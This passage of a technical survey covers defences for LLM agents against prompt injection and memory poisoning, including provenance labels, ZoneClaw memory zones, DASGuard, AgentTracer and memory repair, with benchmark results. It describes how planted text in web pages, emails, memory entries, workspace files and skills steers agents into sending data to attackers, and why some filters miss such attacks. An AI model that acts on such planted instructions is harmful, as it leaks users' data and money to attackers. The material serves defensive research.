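|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Argus lowered the agents' completion rate on normal tasks by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded on three of the four models. Argus worked best against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole credentials. When planted text came from web pages, search results or ordinary files, it stopped only 20–47% of attacks on those three models, because the resulting system activity resembled normal work.

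The researchers also tested CaMeL on GPT-5.1. It stopped 54.8% of attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. CaMeL's security score is far lower here than on AgentDojo. Its design may have been a poor fit for an agent that works through shell commands, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the two would perform elsewhere.

Argus doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted operations, such as writing false content to a file the user asked the agent to edit. It would probably also miss the extra recipient in the invoicing job. Emails to Ana and to a stranger can go through the same mail service and may look like the same connection at the operating-system level, but a label on the recipient field would distinguish them.

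### Tracing an attack afterwards

Records of where data came from are also useful after an attack. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a suspicious tool call and works backwards through the agent's log. It keeps only the part of the log between that call and the closest user request. It then uses the agent's recorded reasoning to reconstruct which earlier results led to which calls, and marks the calls that the user's request doesn't justify. Following those calls back leads to the outside content that started them.

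In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. Text on the download page makes the agent register the attacker's access key and later clear its memory. An investigator who noticed only the cleared memory could use the trace to find and revoke the key. A method that follows data from one call to the next would miss the connection because the call that clears the memory uses no data from the earlier steps.

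AgentTracer identified the call that brought in the planted text in 94.17% of tests, which mixed attack logs with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. However, it relies on the agent's own account of its reasoning, which may be incomplete. It also examines only the part of the log from the latest user request onward, so it could miss delayed attacks such as those in the Gemini demonstrations, where the planted text arrived before the user's last message.

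An investigator also has to know that nobody has altered the log. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on recording what agents do and found that few report using traces protected against tampering. They also found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from an outside source to the final action.

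## Controlling what memory stores and returns

An origin label protects an agent only while the system keeps track of the label. Suppose the office manager's agent is comparing invoicing programs on a system like FIDES. The system labels the review page and the agent's summary as untrusted, so the agent can't send email to an address it found there. After the job, the agent saves a note in a text file saying that the office copies the vendor's support desk on anything about invoicing, and includes the desk's address. The file has no place for a label. Next month the system loads the file alongside the user's real preferences and treats all of it as trusted, so the address passes the check that would have stopped it before.

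In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much weight an agent gives to a remembered entry. They stored a harmless writing convention in its memory, to include a short section on risks and assumptions, and gave it 30 office tasks. The agent added the section in 14 of them, although no user had asked for it. The count fell to 4 when another memory entry limited unrequested additions, and to 0 when the user's request ruled the section out. A user can therefore override a bad entry, but only if they anticipate it.

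A developer can limit what the agent saves, store each entry's origin with it, restrict what a retrieved entry may authorise, and review or delete entries later. The developer could apply all four controls to the support-desk note.

### A narrow write policy

The strictest policy would save only what the user has said or approved. It would probably keep the support-desk note out of the file, but it would also keep out a new project code from a colleague's email unless the user approved it.

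Dash and colleagues consider this tension inherent because the generous saving and retrieval that they blame for the poisoning in MPBench also help agents with long tasks. More memory can cause problems even without an attacker. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, a 2026 study of office assistants and tool-using agents, rule violations were more common with memory than without it and increased as memories accumulated. The increase was most strongly linked to how much memory an agent retrieved and how it summarised that memory.

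Developers can keep a generous policy and filter each record before saving it. The *MemPoison* benchmark, which Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) published in July, tests such filters on 1,227 cases of three types:

- **Single record:** one entry does the harm, such as a false claim that a company's service has moved to a new address.
- **Combined records:** several entries look harmless separately. One mentions a second server, another says it is faster, and another gives the attacker's address for it.
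- **Context-triggered record:** an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as a month-end report that it says to copy to an outsider.

The researchers counted how often the agent's later answer matched the attacker's target, averaged over ten models:

| Defence | Single record | Combined records | Context-triggered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
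| Language-model judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Mixed defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 94% throughout. The consistency check stopped nearly all single-record attacks, but over a fifth of the others still succeeded. It missed these because it checks a record when the agent saves it, before the record is combined with the other records or the trigger that the attack depends on.

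To confirm that combined records work together, Gao and colleagues removed records from what the agent had retrieved and ran the task again. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the answer after removing record $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change after removing both $i$ and $j$, their measure of interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

Suppose a change of 1 means the attack stops. If only record $i$ matters, the result is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, and the result is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The measured average for combined records was 0.18. This dependence on both records probably also explains why weighted retrieval helped most with combined records, since the attack can fail if the search misses one.

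Some context-triggered records look more suspicious when the agent saves them than the paper suggests. For example, a stricter filter might catch a rule that sends financial reports to an outside address. But an attacker can also write records designed to pass the filter. *MemPoison* (2026), an unrelated paper with the same short title, describes an attack on memory systems that save only selected content, with success rates of up to 95%.

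### Storing the origin with the entry

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes that the program record an entry's origin when the agent saves it. The program determines the origin from the channel that delivered the text, such as the user's message or an outside page, and never from its wording. Notes and tool outputs based on untrusted text inherit its label under the combination rule described earlier.

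The label matters when the agent wants to take a consequential action. If an untrusted entry supplied the recipient, the payee or another important value, the program allows the action only in one of two cases:

- Two independent trusted sources confirm the value, for example a company registry and a bank. Several copies of the same web page don't count.
- The user approves this particular action. The approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once, so an attacker can't change the payee afterwards.

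The office manager's agent could therefore keep the note, but the program would block the email to the support desk until one of these conditions was met.

Louck used software to check every possible state of a small model of the design, with three memory entries and up to two sessions. The software found no forbidden action in 3,270 states, but did find one when the program didn't record origins when saving entries. In tests on eight language models, no attack succeeded against the design, while attacks that disguised an entry's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences.

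These guarantees depend on the program labeling every channel correctly, which would fail if a trusted tool were compromised. They also cover only consequential actions, so a false claim stored in memory could still affect the recommendations in an email.

### Instructions spread across workspace files

Agents that work on a computer also keep instructions in ordinary project files, where an attack can build up over several steps. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a project note contains an instruction to include a short diagnostic block in release reports. Later, a settings file defines that block as text from a private notes file. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies the private text into a shared document.

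Their benchmark, ClawTrojan, released in May 2026, has 339 attacks of this kind. Without a defence, 95.5% of the attack steps succeeded on GPT-5.4, and in 89.1% of the attacks every malicious step succeeded. The same model had resisted every attack in the researchers' AgentDojo sample.

However, the researchers had tried the attacks on GPT-5.4 while building the benchmark and repaired those that failed, so 95.5% doesn't measure the risk from an average attack. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a fairer test because the researchers didn't use it in those checks, and 88.0% of the steps still succeeded on it.

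Their defence, DASGuard, follows outside text into the files:

1. It records where each piece of content came from and which later content derives from it.
2. When the agent wants to change a file, DASGuard applies the change to a temporary copy and looks for text that could direct the agent's future behaviour.
3. It traces that text to its source and checks whether the user or the system instructions authorised it.
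4. It removes unauthorised instructions, or marks them as unverified, before saving the file. It blocks unauthorised outside actions completely, because nobody can edit an email after the agent sends it.

DASGuard reduced the share of successful attack steps to 15.8% and the share of fully successful attacks to 5.9%. An adapted version of CaMeL left 74.3% of attack steps successful. Most of DASGuard's effect came from origin tracking, since the rate rose to 92.7% when the researchers removed the source labels. DASGuard also interfered more with harmless work, preserving 87.0% of 92 clean steps, compared with 98.9% without a defence. The study didn't test attackers who knew about DASGuard.

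### Memory zones in ZoneClaw

ZoneClaw (Ma et al., October 2026) lets an agent remember outside claims without acting on them. It divides an OpenClaw-style agent's memory into three zones. The policy zone contains the user's rules, which the agent can't change. The trusted zone contains facts and procedures the agent may act on, and the untrusted zone contains outside claims with their sources.

Four processes share the work. An Observer reads outside content and records claims in the untrusted zone, but can't send messages or take other outside actions. A Gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and trusted zones and decides which to promote to the trusted zone. A Planner and an Executor carry out the user's task without seeing the untrusted zone. The support-desk note would be stored there, so the Executor writing the invoicing email wouldn't read it unless the Gatekeeper promoted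 it.

#### Separate injection and exploitation runs

Each test had two runs. In the injection run, the agent encountered the attacker's text while doing a legitimate task, such as processing unread mail. The researchers then started a new session with the resulting memory files but no conversation history. In this exploitation run, the user made an ordinary request and the attacker did nothing further.

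The agent faced four attacks, on four models. Two added an unwanted recipient or chat channel to a message. The other two replaced an official source of documentation or a product's proper seller. These are the totals over 120 trials per attack:

| Attacker's goal | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, ZoneClaw | Useful tasks completed, no defence | Useful tasks completed, ZoneClaw |
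|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden email recipient | 109 | 0 | 114 | 117 |
| Extra chat channel | 94 | 0 | 119 | 114 |
| False documentation site | 111 | 6 | 9 | 113 |
| False seller | 58 | 0 | 60 | 114 |
| **Total out of 480** | **372** | **6** | **302** | **458** |

The large gain in useful tasks comes from the last two attacks, where following the attacker makes the answer wrong, so the task fails. In the message attacks, the agent could complete the user's request and also help the attacker, so ZoneClaw had little utility to restore. It even caused a few chat tasks to fail, including one where the Executor refused to post because the Planner hadn't passed on the user's authorisation. All six successful attacks were on Qwen3.7-Plus.

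#### What the Gatekeeper promotes

ZoneClaw blocked the planted rule without also blocking useful facts. In 30 trials with only harmless emails, the Gatekeeper promoted all three useful facts every time, and in 30 trials with only the attacker's email, it never promoted the planted rule.

The harmless facts included a travel code and a project name, which were apparently new to the agent. If the Gatekeeper promotes new facts when they look routine, it might also promote a false project name or account number. The main attacks tried to change a procedure or source, so they don't show whether this would happen.

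The Gatekeeper's access to trusted memory was important. When the researchers removed that access, the Gatekeeper promoted the attacker's claims in 46 of 60 trials. Only five of those attacks succeeded, because the Executor usually refused to act on the claims. When the researchers removed the Gatekeeper entirely and copied every claim into trusted memory, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded.

The researchers also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw. One included fake evidence of approval, and the other split the rule between two emails, like the combined records in MemPoison. Neither worked in 15 trials, because untrusted claims can't confirm each other. These tests used one scenario and one model, and the attacker didn't keep revising the text after failures.

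In a separate overhead test, ZoneClaw took 2.3 times as long as an undefended agent and cost 1.7 times as much. On 30 tasks without an attack, ZoneClaw averaged 47.0% and the undefended agent averaged 50.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The prototype enforces its zones through each process's context and tool permissions, not through the operating system. The Gatekeeper also has to process the attacker's claims, which could mislead it.

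### Expiry, review and repair

An expiry date can limit the damage from an entry that passes the earlier controls, but only if the program saves and enforces it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document whose payment instructions are valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

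In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one malicious email was about as effective after 100 harmless sessions as it was immediately. Automatic expiry would eventually remove such a memory entry, but it would also delete lasting preferences unless the user renewed them.

A user can review saved entries, but the support-desk note seems to describe an ordinary office habit. The note would be easier to question if the list showed that it came from a public comment.

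Agents can also try to repair their own memory. Chen and colleagues tested this on 310 cases with 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, using a general repair request that didn't identify the bad entry. The agent removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but it did this and kept all the required harmless memories in only 56.1%. Success on this stricter measure ranged from 21% to 93%, and both extremes used the A-MEM memory system, with different agents and models. A user who checks only that the bad entry is gone could miss the loss of useful ones.

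### Deleting copies and summaries

Yang and colleagues found that planted text can spread to new memory entries, so deleting the original may leave working copies. The support-desk note could leave several:

```
web comment ──> note ──┬──> record of an email ──> monthly summary
                       └──> saved procedure for invoicing emails
```

If the office manager deletes only the note, the agent can still find the outside address in the other three entries. A complete repair requires following every arrow from the comment, deleting the entries that depend on the comment, and rebuilding any summary that also contains useful information.

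*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that, like HERMES, turn records of past work into reusable skills. Poisoned skills triggered in 10 of 25 tasks, and in 8 of 25 after the researchers deleted the records behind them. The paper's headline figure of 80% persistence is the second count divided by the first. The test checked only whether the agent selected a skill that automated detectors judged harmful, and did not run the skill on a live service.

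Studies of deleted secrets show the same problem without an attacker. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret, had the program build a summary, and deleted the original record. One question then recovered the secret in about two-thirds of cases. Recovery was easy because the summary copied the records word for word, but models could also often reconstruct a secret from parts stored separately. Recovery fell to zero when the program deleted or rebuilt every summary made from the deleted record. That required a complete list of each summary's sources, which an ordinary agent may not have.

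Without such a list, related entries are hard to find. In *MemCut* (2026), a language model chose ten of 20 candidate conversation turns to delete as well. The secrets were still recoverable in 39–76% of cases, mainly because the candidates didn't include all the relevant evidence.

A program can instead restore the whole memory to a version saved before the attack, but this discards everything useful the agent has learned since. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective repair. An agent had saved a false button name as an observation, a general fact and a short answer. The repair removed all three entries, kept the harmless memories and wrote correct replacements. A full reset also removed the false name, but the agent then gave a different wrong answer because it had lost useful context.

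Some entries combine a planted instruction with a true fact, so deleting the entry would lose the fact too. In tests for *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, no automatic method removed such instructions without also deleting other memories, so its recovery tool sets these entries aside for a person to review. Few systems offer recovery tools. *Always-On Agents* (June 2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes, and none of the works it coded reported how well recovery worked after memory was corrupted.
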